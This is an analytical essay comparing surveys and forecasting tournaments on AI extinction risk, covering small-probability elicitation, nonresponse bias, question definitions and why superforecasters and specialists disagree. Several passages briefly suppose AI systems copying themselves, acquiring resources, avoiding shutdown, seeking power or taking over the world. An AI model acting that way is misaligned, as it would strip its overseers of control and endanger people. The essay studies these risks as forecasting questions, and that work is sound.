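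Visual aids of this sort can help people take small probabilities seriously. In a 2001 study by Phaedra Corso and colleagues, people who saw a logarithmic scale or an array of dots adjusted the amount they would pay to reduce a small risk of death according to the size of the reduction. People who saw no visual aid hardly adjusted it. But the researchers told participants the probabilities, whereas a forecaster has to estimate one, and a ladder that makes numbers easier to understand might also anchor that estimate.

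Researchers could test whether a ladder of example risks influences forecasters' estimates by randomly giving them ladders of different lengths. The lowest rung could be 1 in 10,000 for one group and 1 in a billion for the other. If the second group gives much lower estimates, the ladder is influencing their answers. If the estimates hardly differ, they are more likely to reflect what forecasters believe. The XPT public survey gives some reason to expect that the ladder will influence answers, at least among non-experts.

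Karger and colleagues proposed three other changes before the XPT began. The first was to let forecasters choose their own cut-off points. A forecaster would say how many deaths have only a 1% or 0.1% chance of occurring, instead of giving a probability for a set number of deaths. This avoids asking for a tiny probability directly, though the forecaster still has to know what 0.1% means. *The Psychometric Properties of Probability and Quantile Forecasts* (Zhu, Petrov and colleagues, 2024) compares this kind of question with ordinary probability questions. The same people answered some of the questions in both formats, which is a good way to separate the effect of a format from differences between people.

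The second proposal is to split a catastrophe into steps and ask for the probability of each step, given the ones before it. Karger and colleagues intend this partly to make forecasters slower to give tiny probabilities, but it could push their estimates too high. If an outcome requires six steps and each has a 10% chance, its probability is one in a million. A forecaster who is uncomfortable going below 30%, and so gives 30% for every step, will get 0.07%, over 700 times as much, even though none of the six answers looks unreasonable.

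Their third proposal concerns how organisers score forecasts. Tournaments often use the Brier score, here a penalty from 0 (best) to 2 (worst), which barely distinguishes one small probability from another. A logarithmic score distinguishes them sharply. These are the scores for three forecasts of an event that then happens:

| Forecast | Brier penalty | Logarithmic score |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 1.96 | −4.6 |
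| 0.01% | 1.9996 | −9.2 |
| 0% | 2 | minus infinity |

Under the Brier score, a forecaster loses almost nothing by writing 0.01% when they believe 1%. Under the logarithmic score, the same carelessness could bring a very large penalty, and a forecast of zero for an event that then happens brings an infinite one. Neither score helps with forecasts of extinction, because no forecaster would be alive to be penalized if it happened.

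Scoring forecasts of small probabilities also requires many events that people can check. If a forecaster gives 1% to each of 300 independent events, about three should happen. For forecasts of one in a million, the same test would need 3 million events. Karger and colleagues therefore suggest practice in simulated worlds, where researchers know the true probabilities, and Morris describes plans to use such worlds to test top forecasters. They admit that training in one subject often transfers poorly to another, so a forecaster who learns to recognise a one-in-a-million chance in a simulated climate may be no better at recognising one in AI.

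Consistency checks take less work and don't require anyone to know the right answer. One XPT participant recalled seeing others give an event a higher probability by 2030 than by 2050, which can't be right. Software could flag such answers immediately. It could also show forecasters what their numbers imply, for instance that they consider AI extinction as likely as a particular person dying from lightning, and let them revise whichever number they trust less.

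## Who agrees to answer, and what each survey counts as catastrophe

Most of the researchers invited to ESPAI didn't answer it. If worried researchers were more willing to answer than relaxed ones, the published median would be too high even if dread, unfamiliarity and question wording had no effect on the answers. Surveys also ask about different events, so two groups with identical beliefs can accurately report different numbers.

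### The 85% who didn't answer ESPAI

Grace and colleagues sent the 2023 survey to 18,459 working email addresses and got answers from 15% of them. To avoid attracting only people who worry about AI, they gave the topic in the invitation as "the future of AI progress" without mentioning risk, offered $50 for taking part and sent at least four reminders. But the emails linked to earlier rounds and listed the organisers' affiliations, so a well-informed recipient could have guessed that the survey would ask about risk. When Grace varied the logos and affiliations in 2022, however, she saw no systematic effect on response rates.

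The team also looked up public information about 369 people who responded and 589 who didn't. Researchers in industry were 61% as likely to respond as the average, women 66% as likely, and people with at least 1,000 citations 69% as likely. Correcting for industry's lower response rate would hardly change the overall figure, because industry and academia both had a median of 5% for extinction or similar disempowerment. People in Asia also responded a little less often, and respondents who had studied there had a median of 10%, so more answers from Asia would, if anything, raise the overall figure.

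However, this check compares only people's jobs, sex and location, so it can't show whether a professor who deleted the invitation had different opinions from a similar professor who accepted it.

Grace puts a limit on the effect of people dropping out partway. About 95% of those who answered anything reached the end, and about 95% of those answered the extinction question there. If everyone who dropped out or skipped the question was among the least concerned, the true median would be the answer now at the 45th percentile, which is still 5%.

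That calculation leaves out people who opened the survey and left without answering anything, about 15% of those who opened it. On ESPAI's question about long-run outcomes, 57.8% of respondents gave extremely bad outcomes a probability of 5% or more. If everyone who left would have answered below 5%, that share would fall to 49% and the median to just below 5%. This is very much a worst case, since those who left could have seen at most three pages of questions, and only the third mentioned extinction.

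Thomas Dietterich, a former president of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, declined to take part after reading the questions because he thought many came from an "AI-doomer" perspective, according to Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks*. In 2024, Grace gave people who didn't want to take the survey a link where they could explain why. Only 12 did, and two of them wanted to prevent consequences they expected from such research, such as advocacy for slowing AI down. Grace thinks it unlikely that as many as 10% of non-respondents had motives like these. If 10% did, and all of them would have answered below 5%, about 53% of everyone invited would still answer 5% or above.

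A much larger group never opened the survey, and here a small difference in opinion would be enough to change the result:

- respondents were 15% of those invited, and 57.8% of them answered 5% or more
- for the median of everyone invited to be at least 5%, half of them must answer 5% or more
- so the share among non-respondents must be at least (50% − 0.15 × 57.8%) / 0.85, or about 49%

If non-respondents were just 9 percentage points less likely than respondents to answer 5% or more, the true median would be below 5%, though perhaps only slightly. For it to be as low as the 0.38% that superforecasters gave in the XPT, more than half of the non-respondents would have to answer 0.38% or less.

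Grace's best reply is that respondents who had given the subject little thought also had a median of 5% for extinction or similar disempowerment. Worry about AI extinction is unlikely to be why these people spent 15 minutes on a survey. This is good evidence against the idea that worried researchers answered in disproportionate numbers, but weaker evidence against the idea that dismissive researchers declined to answer.

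Offering researchers different amounts of money could help test for this. In a 2023 pilot, offering $50 substantially raised the response rate, and Grace suggests paying some people much more. If researchers who answer only for $300 gave lower estimates than those who answer for $50, the people who never answer would probably give even lower estimates.

### How the XPT found its specialists

ESPAI at least started from a list of everyone who had published in certain places. No such list exists for specialists in existential risk, and the XPT's specialists came disproportionately from effective altruism, a movement that tries to work out how to do the most good. Many of its members consider AI one of the greatest threats to humanity. About 42% of the specialists had attended an effective altruism meetup, compared with 9% of the superforecasters.

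These ties could help explain why the tournament's nuclear and biorisk specialists gave estimates closer to the AI specialists' than to the superforecasters'. People who go to the same meetups hear the same arguments and learn which numbers others consider reasonable.

Meetup attendees could have raised the AI specialists' median, which was 3%, by a surprisingly large amount. In a group of about thirty, a 95% confidence interval for the median usually starts near the tenth-lowest answer. The interval here starts at 0.49%, so the tenth-lowest answer was probably about half a percent. If 42% of the AI specialists had attended a meetup and they gave the highest estimates, leaving them out would reduce the median to roughly that level and remove most of the gap with the superforecasters.

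The overlap is probably not that perfect, and leaving these people out might not make the sample fairer. Someone who studies AI and concludes that it might kill everyone has a good reason to seek out others who think so, so a survey that left them out would be excluding people for their conclusions. The organisers could learn more by comparing the estimates of AI specialists who had and hadn't attended, although with about thirty people they could detect only a very large difference.

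### Asking the people who worry most

Estimates can be high when respondents are strongly selected, as in a February 2026 survey of people about to attend the Summit on Existential Security, an invitation-only meeting for leaders in existential-risk and AI safety work. The published results cover the 59 respondents who agreed to share their answers. Their median probability of "human extinction or permanent human disempowerment before 2100" was 25%, and the mean was 34%. Nine answered 70% or more.

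The lowest answer was 5%, the same as the median in ESPAI. The odds ratio between the two medians is 6.3, almost as large as the gap between specialists and superforecasters in the XPT.

The organisers warn that their sample probably skews towards people who had already decided that these risks deserve attention. People who dismiss the risk of AI extinction don't become leaders in preventing it. One critic objected that the invitations also favoured a single cluster of views within AI safety, representing perhaps 30% of the thinking in the field. The 25% figure is a reasonable summary of what the people at this meeting believed, but AI researchers in general may hold quite different views, so it is a poor guide to theirs.

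The figure is also high because the question was broad. It covered every cause, including nuclear war and pandemics, and "permanent human disempowerment" can mean many things. One respondent put extinction below 10% and thought disempowerment was a much greater danger. Another wouldn't count it as disempowerment if human preferences still had a major influence on the future, even if humans as they exist today were gone.

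### What each study asked

The best-known medians all answer different questions:

| Study | Outcome | Cause | Deadline | Assumption | Median |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ESPAI, long-run outcomes (2023) | "Extremely bad (e.g. human extinction)" | Machines better than humans at every task | None | Such machines will exist | 5% |
| ESPAI, plain question (2023) | Extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment | AI advances | None | None | 5% |
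| XPT, extinction (2022) | Extinction, or fewer than 5,000 people left | AI | 2100 | None | AI specialists 3%, superforecasters 0.38% |
| XPT, catastrophe (2022) | More than 10% of humanity dies within five years | AI | 2100 | None | AI specialists 12%, superforecasters 2.13% |
| LEAP (2026) | More than 10% of humanity dies | AI | 2100 | Slow or rapid progress to 2030 | Specialists 2% if slow, 10% if rapid |
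| Summit survey (2026) | Extinction or permanent disempowerment | Any | 2100 | None | 25% |

The XPT's extinction question is the strictest, because it counts only outcomes that leave fewer than 5,000 people alive. If an AI took over the world and kept a million people alive in a reserve, ESPAI's plain question would count it, but the XPT's extinction question wouldn't. Some XPT teams relied heavily on this strictness. They argued that an AI would have to hunt people down to get below 5,000, since about two million people live in the Sahara and isolated tribes alone may number about ten thousand.

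Here is how one person with fixed beliefs could answer two of these questions. Imagine a researcher who thinks that, if machines ever outperform humans at everything, there is a 5% chance of an extremely bad long-run outcome. This researcher also thinks that:

- there is a 1 in 2 chance that such machines will exist early enough to cause a disaster by 2100
- if they do, and the outcome is extremely bad, there is a 1 in 2 chance that the disaster comes before 2100
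- a third of those disasters would leave fewer than 5,000 survivors, and the rest would leave many people alive but powerless

The researcher's answer to ESPAI's question about long-run outcomes is 5%. If we ignore the small risk from less capable AI, their answer to the XPT's extinction question is 5% × 1/2 × 1/2 × 1/3, or 0.42%. Both answers follow from the same beliefs, yet the odds ratio between them is 12.6, which is larger than the gap between specialists and superforecasters.

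The fractions are invented, but some real answers show effects of similar size. Among XPT participants, the superforecasters' median odds were 5.7 times as high for the death of more than 10% of humanity as for extinction, and the AI specialists' were 4.4 times as high.

After the tournament, the Forecasting Research Institute also asked some participants to assume that artificial general intelligence (AGI), here roughly meaning cheap AI that can fully replace human labour, exists by 2070. These are the medians for 78 superforecasters and just over 20 AI specialists:

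| Probability of extinction | Superforecasters | AI specialists | Odds ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| From AI by 2100, with no assumption | 0.225% | 2% | 9.0 |
| By 2100, if AGI exists by 2070 | 1% | 6% | 6.3 |
| By 2200, if AGI exists by 2070 | 3% | 7% | 2.4 |

The superforecasters' odds rose nearly fourteenfold with the assumption and the extra century. The gap between the two groups is ninefold in the first row but small in the last, so how much they seem to disagree depends on which row a report uses. Part of the rise may come from looser wording, because the follow-up questions didn't set a threshold of 5,000 survivors or specify that AI had to be the cause. The ratios are also rough because there were so few specialists.

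Deadlines seem to affect the answers of the AI researchers in ESPAI much less. Limiting the plain question to the next 100 years barely lowered their estimates, so most of them apparently expect the danger, if it comes, fairly soon. Whether a question counts disempowerment or only extinction could matter more. Grace says that some respondents' written comments mentioned outcomes other than extinction, and that AI researchers often seem more concerned about those outcomes. She takes this as some evidence that literal extinction accounts for only a small part of their estimates.

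Different definitions can therefore explain a lot of the gap between ESPAI's estimates and those of the XPT's superforecasters. They can't explain the gap between the two groups within the XPT in the same way, because both had the same threshold and deadline.

### When a percentage isn't a probability

One question in LEAP's first wave was easy to misreport. It described slow, moderate and rapid scenarios for AI progress and asked what percentage of LEAP panellists would choose each one, at the end of 2030, as the closest match to reality. On average, specialists predicted that 23% would choose the rapid scenario and 28% the slow one. The Forecasting Research Institute initially reported these figures as the chances of rapid and slow progress.

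Readers objected that a predicted share of votes isn't a probability. A forecaster who expects a candidate to get 55% of the vote may be 90% sure that the candidate will win. The institute agreed and changed its report, which now describes the 23% as a share of panellists.

The difference can be large. Suppose a panellist thinks there is a 20% chance of rapid progress. If it happens, 80% of the panel will choose the rapid scenario, and if it doesn't, 5% will. The average of the possible vote shares is 0.2 × 80% + 0.8 × 5%, or 20%, which here matches the panellist's probability. But the most likely share is 5%, and a panellist who reported that would seem to think rapid progress a quarter as likely as they actually do.

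This matters for catastrophe estimates because LEAP's 2026 forecasts depend on the scenario. Anyone who wants a single overall figure has to weight the estimates for rapid and slow progress by how likely each scenario is. Using these vote shares as the weights would assume that every panellist reported an average and that the panel will vote in line with what happens.

### The survey in which only 3% named existential risk

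*What are AI researchers worried about?* (O'Donovan, Gurakan and colleagues, 2026) seems at first to contradict ESPAI. In the summer of 2024, the team at University College London asked AI researchers, "What one thing most worries you about AI?" and received 3,718 free-text answers. The team assigned each answer to up to three of 51 categories. Existential risk came up in 3.4% of answers, far behind malicious use (10.6%), other misuse (9.9%) and misinformation (8.8%).

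The team had first published results from the survey in *Visions, values, voices* (2025). In *Are AI researchers concerned about the existential threat of AI?*, team member Karanam answered that the survey "suggests not".

The 3.4% depends somewhat on how answers were categorized. Another 4.0% of answers were about aligning or controlling AI, and 1.0% were about disempowerment. Together, the three categories cover at most 8.4% of answers, if none overlap. So even by this broader count, few AI researchers name anything like extinction as their greatest worry.

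But this is compatible with a median probability of 5%. Someone who gives extinction a 5% chance may regard a flood of AI-generated misinformation as certain, or as already under way, and sensibly name that instead. If every AI researcher thought this way, the median for extinction would be 5% and nobody would name it.

ESPAI respondents held the same combination of views. Of these respondents, 86% thought the spread of false information deserved substantial or extreme concern. About 68% considered good outcomes from highly advanced AI more likely than bad ones, yet nearly half of that group gave extremely bad outcomes a probability of at least 5%. The London survey's finding that 87% of researchers think AI's benefits outweigh or balance its risks is also compatible with concern about those risks.

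The 3.4% does count against much higher estimates. If the typical researcher put the chance of extinction at 50%, it's hard to believe so few would mention it. The figure also shows that most AI researchers don't think of extinction first when nobody brings it up. O'Donovan and colleagues criticise ESPAI for asking researchers to put a probability on extinction, which they think hides how uncertain and varied researchers' views are. An open question avoids putting extinction into people's heads, which helps in finding out what they care about, but it doesn't measure how likely they think extinction is.

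The London survey has its own selection problem. The team emailed 99,516 people who had posted AI papers to a preprint archive, offering no payment. They report that 7.6% responded, counting everyone who started the survey. Grace puts the response rate at 4%, which matches the 4,260 people whose answers the team analysed. By either measure, over nine in ten of the people invited did not respond, and nobody knows what worries them most.

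Respondents who thought AGI inevitable were also more likely to mention existential risk or alignment (about 5%, compared with 1% of those who didn't). A future survey could ask the open question and then ask the same people for a probability of extinction, which would show how many of those who worry most about misinformation also give extinction a 5% chance.

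## What superforecasters and specialists disagree about

Surveys that define catastrophe differently can get different estimates from people who agree. But in the XPT both groups answered the same question, and the AI specialists put the odds of extinction about eight times as high as the superforecasters did. The tournament gave each side months to change the other's mind, and a smaller project in 2023 asked people at the two extremes to work out why they disagreed. Both projects provide evidence on how much of the gap comes from different beliefs about the world.

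### From private forecasts to team debate

The organisers hoped that participants would persuade each other. Their call for participants, *Participate in the Hybrid Forecasting-Persuasion Tournament*, promised teamwork on explanations that would change other people's views in the right direction. Ezra Karger describes the four stages in *Ezra Karger on what superforecasters and experts think about existential risks*:

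1. Participants made forecasts alone, before seeing anyone else's.
2. Superforecasters joined teams of superforecasters and specialists joined teams of specialists. They discussed the questions and revised their forecasts.
3. The organisers merged superforecaster teams with specialist teams, and everyone could revise again.
4. Each team saw the other teams' forecasts and could revise one last time.

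Participants wrote more than five million words. Teammates voted on whose comments and explanations were most useful, and the winners received cash prizes. Matt Clancy, who used the results in *The Returns to Science in the Presence of Technological Risk* (2023), says participants typically spent dozens of hours on the tournament.

These were the medians for extinction from AI by 2100:

| | Superforecasters | AI specialists | Gap in percentage points | Odds ratio |
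|---|---|---|---|---|
| Private forecasts | 0.5% | 6% | 5.5 | 12.7 |
| Final forecasts | 0.38% | 3% | 2.6 | 8.1 |

The gap in percentage points more than halved, but the odds ratio fell by only about a third. The specialists accounted for all of the narrowing, since the superforecasters' median moved slightly further from the specialists' original position.

Even this much convergence may not be due to debate. Karger says the change is statistically significant if the forecasts are independent, but he doesn't put much weight on that. AI safety was getting more attention at the time, which could have reassured some specialists. About half of the specialists also dropped out, compared with about a fifth of the superforecasters. If the most worried specialists were the most likely to leave, the median could have fallen without anybody changing their mind. Karger guesses that those who left wouldn't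 have changed their forecasts much.

### Why so little changed

The format was probably part of the problem. Karger read the discussions as they happened and found some excellent and others like "two 10-year-olds arguing". In one kind of exchange, a specialist would cite the estimates in Toby Ord's book *The Precipice*, and a superforecaster would reply that one philosopher's opinion isn't evidence. The two sides argued mostly through written comments, and by the time they met, many participants were tired of the tournament. One later recalled wanting to set up calls to discuss the disagreements in depth.

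A lack of convergence is also not that strange, because two sides can agree about a new argument without their estimates getting closer. If both sides agree that an argument should double the odds of extinction, the specialists go from 3% to 5.8% and the superforecasters from 0.38% to 0.76%, but the odds ratio between them is still 8.1. Sharing arguments brings their estimates closer only if one side hadn't already taken the arguments into account, or if the two sides disagree about how strong the arguments are and one side gives way.

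People can also treat the other side's opinion as evidence in itself. A superforecaster who thought specialists were as likely to be right as other superforecasters should have moved a long way towards them, and vice versa. Neither side moved that far, so each apparently trusted its own judgment much more than the other's.

In their 2025 journal article, Karger and colleagues offer a less flattering explanation. Participants may have been looking for evidence to confirm what they already believed, and felt freer to do so on questions where no outcome would embarrass them any time soon. Karger and colleagues say the result would be more puzzling if participants had been weighing evidence methodically, as Bayes' rule requires.

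Two of their findings fit this account. People who believed strongly in AI risk gave particularly extreme forecasts on long-range questions but not on short-range ones. They also overestimated other people's long-range forecasts of AI risk.

Both findings also have more innocent explanations. Someone who expects dangerous AI in the 2040s has no reason to make an unusual forecast for 2024, so a belief about timing would produce the first pattern. The second could come from the common habit of assuming that other people think as we do, without any biased search for evidence. Neither group's forecasts for 2100 can be checked soon, so the lack of feedback could have made both groups more stubborn. Even if the journal article's explanation is right, it doesn't show whose estimate is further from the truth.

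Dread could lead people to look for confirming evidence, but any strongly held belief might do the same, including a belief that predictions of doom are usually silly.

### Rewarding people for predicting each other

On the long-range questions, participants gave their own estimates and also predicted what the superforecasters and the specialists would say. The organisers rewarded only these predictions, but the published results focus mainly on participants' own estimates.

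Karger and colleagues had proposed reciprocal scoring before the tournament as a way to reward forecasters. In the basic version, researchers randomly assign highly accurate forecasters to two teams, and each team predicts the other's median answer. If the teams can't communicate and each expects the other to work hard, a team's best strategy is to submit the most reasonable answer it can find, because the other team will probably reach the same one. Researchers can score the predictions within days.

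John Maynard Keynes described a similar game, a newspaper contest in which readers win by choosing the faces that other readers will choose. Such games can have several equilibria, where nobody gains by changing only their own answer. For example, if every forecaster expects the others to write 50%, each should write 50% too, even if it is a poor estimate. The organisers therefore need rules that discourage collusion and lazy guessing.

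In an earlier experiment, Karger and his collaborators tested the method on 1,500 members of the public, using short-range questions whose answers they could later check. One group of 500 received no reward for accuracy. Another earned money for being close to the truth, and the last earned money for being close to superforecasters' forecasts. Both paid groups were more accurate than the unpaid one, and about as accurate as each other.

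This result is encouraging for short-range questions, where superforecasters have a good record and copying them usually brings people closer to the truth, but they have no record on AI extinction. Suppose the best estimate given all the evidence is 10% and the superforecasters' median is 0.4%. A participant who knew both numbers would earn more by predicting 0.4%. Karger and colleagues therefore call reciprocal scoring a "silver standard" and treat real outcomes as the gold standard. A high score shows that someone put in some effort and understands what other people think, but a whole group can score well while sharing a mistake.

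The participants who best predicted others' answers also gave lower probabilities of catastrophe. Part of this correlation may just reflect whose views were closest to the group being predicted, since anyone who has a low estimate and assumes that others agree will predict the superforecasters' answers well without any special insight. To that extent, the correlation doesn't support the low estimates.

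### Eleven sceptics and eleven worried specialists

Some readers objected that XPT participants had too many questions and never got deeply into the arguments about AI. In April and May 2023, the Forecasting Research Institute responded with an adversarial collaboration, in which people who disagree work together to find out why. Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues describe it in *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*.

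The sceptical group consisted of nine superforecasters and two specialists, all of whom had given very low estimates in the XPT. The concerned group consisted of 11 specialists recommended by staff at the project's funder, Open Philanthropy, and by other people in effective altruism. The organisers chose the two groups because they disagreed strongly, so the participants represent two extremes rather than the typical superforecaster or specialist.

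For eight weeks, participants read background material, made forecasts and argued online and on video calls. The median sceptic spent 80 hours on this and the median concerned participant 31. Participants estimated the probability that AI would cause an existential catastrophe by 2100, defined as either extinction or a collapse lasting at least a million years. A collapse meant fewer than a million people alive or a world economy smaller than $1 trillion a year.

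| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Median sceptic | 0.10% | 0.12% |
| Median concerned participant | 25% | 20% |
| Odds ratio | 333 | 208 |

Some of this modest change had causes other than argument. Of the six concerned participants who lowered their estimates, three attributed the decrease to the attention that policymakers and the public had begun to give AI risk after the release of GPT-4.

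The two sides could summarise each other's arguments well, both during the project and in follow-up surveys, so misunderstanding probably isn't the main cause of the gap. Spending longer on the project probably wouldn't have moved the sceptics much either, since 80 hours hardly did.

### Which answers would change their minds

Much of the project was a search for cruxes, here meaning near-term questions whose answers would change someone's estimate for 2100. One of the best was whether METR, an organisation that tests AI systems for dangerous abilities, or a similar group would find before 2030 that AI could copy itself, acquire resources and avoid being shut down.

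According to Karger, the sceptics gave this a probability of about 1%, and said that it would raise their estimate of catastrophe from 0.1% to 1%. A consistent forecaster's current estimate is a weighted average of the estimates they would have after each possible answer:

*current estimate = P(yes) × estimate if yes + P(no) × estimate if no*

With the sceptics' numbers, 0.1% = 1% × 1% + 99% × (estimate if no), so a "no" would lower their estimate only to about 0.09%. A "yes" would raise it tenfold, to 1%, but they think a "yes" is so unlikely that they would expect to learn almost nothing from the question. The concerned participants would find a "no" reassuring, because several years would have passed without these abilities appearing.

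Rosenberg and colleagues calculated how much learning the answer to each question would, on average, narrow the gap between the two sides. For the median pair of one sceptic and one concerned participant, the METR question would narrow a gap of 22.7 percentage points by about 1.2 points.

This makes the disagreement seem very hard to resolve, but the calculation covers only one question at a time. Several surprises by 2030 could have a much larger effect, since each would also make people doubt the view behind their mistaken forecast. Participants may also be bad at predicting how they would react.

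The two groups' other cruxes were mostly different. The concerned participants' estimates depended more on progress in alignment research. They also depended heavily on whether major powers went to war for at least a year by 2030, perhaps because a war could speed up investment in AI. The sceptics' estimates depended more on new lethal technologies and real demonstrations of AI seeking power in harmful ways. Near-term economic effects and progress in many AI capabilities, which people often argue about, were weak cruxes for both groups.

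Both groups said they would learn a lot from seeing their peers change their minds. Rosenberg and colleagues think the more likely reason is that people would take such a change as a sign that important new information had come out, though it could also be conformity.

A disagreement about the burden of proof underlies these differences. The sceptics assumed that the world usually changes slowly, distrusted theoretical arguments with many steps, and wanted to see dangerous behaviour in real systems. The concerned participants started from what has often happened to less capible species when a more capable one arrived. They were more willing to rely on theory, and thought that waiting for a demonstration might mean acting too late.

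### Near agreement over a thousand years

The two groups agreed on more than their risk estimates for 2100 suggest. The median sceptic gave a 90% chance that "powerful AI" would exist by 2100, and the median concerned participant gave 88%. The definition required AI to exceed human cognitive performance in more than 95% of economically relevant domains.

The sceptics and the concerned group also estimated the chance that AI would do severe harm within the next thousand years. Severe harm included human extinction, misaligned AI causing the population to fall by half, and AI problems reducing human wellbeing below 4 on a ten-point scale. The median estimates were 30% for the sceptics and 40% for the concerned group, an odds ratio of only 1.6.

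Much of the disagreement about 2100 therefore seems to be about timing. When asked when AI would displace humans as the main force determining the future, the median concerned participant said 2045 and the median sceptic said 2450.

But the longer deadline only partly explains the agreement, because the thousand-year question also counted milder outcomes. If a sceptic's 30% came from the same risk every year, about 2.7% would fall before 2100, over twenty times the sceptics' 0.12% for existential catastrophe. They must expect most of the danger to come later than a constant risk implies, or think that most of the bad outcomes would fall well short of existential catastrophe, and they probably do both.

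Nor is the disagreement mainly about whether AI will match people at cognitive work this century. If an AI catastrophe requires powerful AI, the groups' medians imply roughly these probabilities of catastrophe by 2100, given that powerful AI exists by then:

- sceptics: 0.12% / 90%, or 0.13%
- concerned participants: 20% / 88%, or 23%

Nearly all of the gap between the groups remains. They disagree about what happens after powerful AI arrives. Some sceptics argued that AI would also need strong physical abilities to do severe damage, and that humans would still be needed for a long tail of tasks. The groups also disagreed about how often AI systems would develop goals that could lead to extinction, how hard it would be to kill everyone, and how well society would respond to the danger.

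The XPT found a similar pattern. Specialists expected advanced AI by 2046 and superforecasters by 2060. Specialists expected AI to have written three *New York Times* bestsellers by 2038, and superforecasters by 2050. These dates are only 12 to 14 years apart, but AI specialists gave a 25% probability that the world economy would grow by more than 15% in a single year before 2100, while superforecasters gave 2% to 3%. In the discussions, people with low estimates of AI risk were also more optimistic that researchers would solve alignment and that people would choose not to use dangerous systems.

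### What dread would have predicted

Specialists and superforecasters disagreed more about economic growth than about extinction. The odds ratio between the groups was somewhere between 11 and 16 for growth and 8.1 for extinction. If dread were the main reason for the specialists' high estimates, the groups should have disagreed much less about growth, because few people dread a boom. A belief that AI will transform the world very quickly would explain both gaps.

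Specialists put the chance of extinction from natural causes, such as an asteroid impact, at 0.004% by 2100, and superforecasters gave almost the same estimate. Extinction is surely dreadful whatever the cause, so a general dread of it should have produced a gap here too. The result also counts against the idea that specialists avoid writing very small numbers.

It doesn't rule out dread of AI in particular. Forecasters can estimate asteroid risk from the record of past impacts, which leaves little room for feeling to affect the estimate, but they have no comparable record for AI.

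Sceptics gave severe harm from AI a 30% chance over the next thousand years, which counts against the simplest version of the idea that they give low estimates because they can't bear to think about catastrophe. Many of them also considered their own estimates for this century worryingly high, and one wrote that "for us a 1% risk is a high risk".

Superforecasters in the XPT gave later dates than specialists even for AI-written bestsellers, which threaten hardly anyone's life. A general expectation that things change slowly therefore seems a better explanation for putting the danger in 2450 than the comfort of choosing a date by which everyone now alive will be dead.

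Other results fit either account. Three concerned participants lowered their estimates because policymakers had started to pay attention. They may have revised a belief about how society would respond, or they may have felt less helpless. The reasons people give in a debate can also rationalise a feeling they already had, and the project didn't measure participants' dread. Rosenberg and colleagues say the lack of convergence raises questions about how far explicit arguments drive people's beliefs.

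On balance, the evidence favours explaining the gap between superforecasters and specialists by their disagreements about speed, the burden of proof and human response, rather than by dread. Those disagreements predict where the two groups agree and where they don't, which dread mostly fails to do.

### Who has been right about AI so far

The XPT's short-range questions allow a limited check on these beliefs. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* reports the probabilities that each group had given to what actually happened on four measures of AI progress:

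| Outcome | Superforecasters | Specialists |
|---|---|---|
| Score on MATH (competition mathematics) | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| Score on MMLU (exam questions in many subjects) | 7.2% | 25% |
| Score on QuALITY (questions about long texts) | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold-medal performance at the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |
| Average | 9.7% | 24.6% |

Both groups underestimated AI's abilities, the superforecasters more so. The specialists gave each of the four outcomes two to four times the probability that the superforecasters did. The results favour the specialists' view of AI progress by a factor closer to two to four than to the 65 or so we would get by multiplying the four ratios. Multiplying them would treat the outcomes as independent, but faster-than-expected improvement in language models probably explains most of what happened on all four.

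Specialists also expected faster progress in climate technology than superforecasters did, but there they were wrong. Their median forecast for the 2024 cost of hydrogen made with renewable electricity was $3.50 per kilogram, the superforecasters' was $4.50, and the actual cost was $7.50. Specialists predicted that 0.60 million tonnes of carbon dioxide a year would be captured directly from the air and superforecasters predicted 0.32 million, but the actual figure was 0.01 million. Specialists may have done better on AI partly because they tend to expect rapid change in their own fields, and AI happened to change rapidly.

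Over all 38 questions, the two groups were about equally accurate, and accuracy had almost no correlation with estimates of long-term risk. This isn't very surprising, because people with high and low estimates of AI risk made similar short-range forecasts, so the events of 2024 can't show which side is right about 2100.

A more worried group of forecasters has had mixed results too. Epoch AI analysed predictions about 2025 from 421 people, three-quarters of whom gave more than a 10% chance that machines better than humans at every task would lead to extremely bad outcomes. Their median forecast for the best score on FrontierMath, a very hard mathematics benchmark, was 40%, and the actual score was 40.7%. But they expected three leading AI companies to have a combined annualised revenue of $16 billion, and the actual figure was $30.4 billion. They also expected 2% of Americans to name technology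 as the country's most important problem, about three times the real figure. Those who expected human-level machines by 2030 were no more accurate than those who expected them later.

### Why faster progress needn't mean a higher risk

It's tempting to conclude that people who underestimated AI progress must also have underestimated the risk of catastrophe. Whether they did depends on what their estimates were based on. If catastrophe requires powerful AI, then:

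*P(catastrophe by 2100) = P(powerful AI by 2100) × P(catastrophe by 2100, given powerful AI)*

The sceptics in the 2023 project already put the chance that powerful AI would be developed at 90%. If faster progress made them certain it would be and changed nothing else, their estimate of catastrophe would rise only from 0.12% to 0.13%.

Earlier arrival would also leave more time for something to go wrong before 2100. Suppose a superforecaster expected advanced AI in 2060, with a small constant risk every year after that, and now expects it in 2045. The period of risk before 2100 grows from 40 years to 55, so the estimate should rise by a factor of about 1.4, far less than the factor of eight needed to go from 0.38% to 3%.

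The effect could be much larger if speed is dangerous in itself, for instance because researchers and governments have less time to prepare. LEAP's specialists evidently believe something like this, since they put the odds of catastrophe about five times higher in the scenario with rapid progress. A superforecaster who had counted on a slow, well-regulated rollout should also revise their estimate by more than a factor of 1.4. But someone who thinks AI will remain a tool can see the olympiad result as evidence that it is an extremely good one. The result shows that AI can solve hard mathematical problems, but is much weaker evidence about whether AI systems will seek power or whether people would stop them if they did.

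Superforecasters have raised their expectations a great deal. In LEAP's eighth wave, conducted in April and May 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute asked how important AI would be by 2040. Superforecasters gave a 34% chance that it would be comparable to a technology of the century, such as electricity, and a 23% chance that it would be comparable to a technology of the millennium, such as agriculture. Specialists gave 35% and 24%. Superforecasters now expect faster progress than specialists do on one measure, the date when AI will complete eight-hour software tasks with 80% reliability. Their median was 2028, compared with 2030 for specialists.

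If the earlier gap came mainly from different expectations about AI's abilities, the two groups' estimates of catastrophe should now be much closer too. Any wide gap that remains when both groups assume rapid progress must come from another disagreement, such as what goals AI systems will have or how people will respond.
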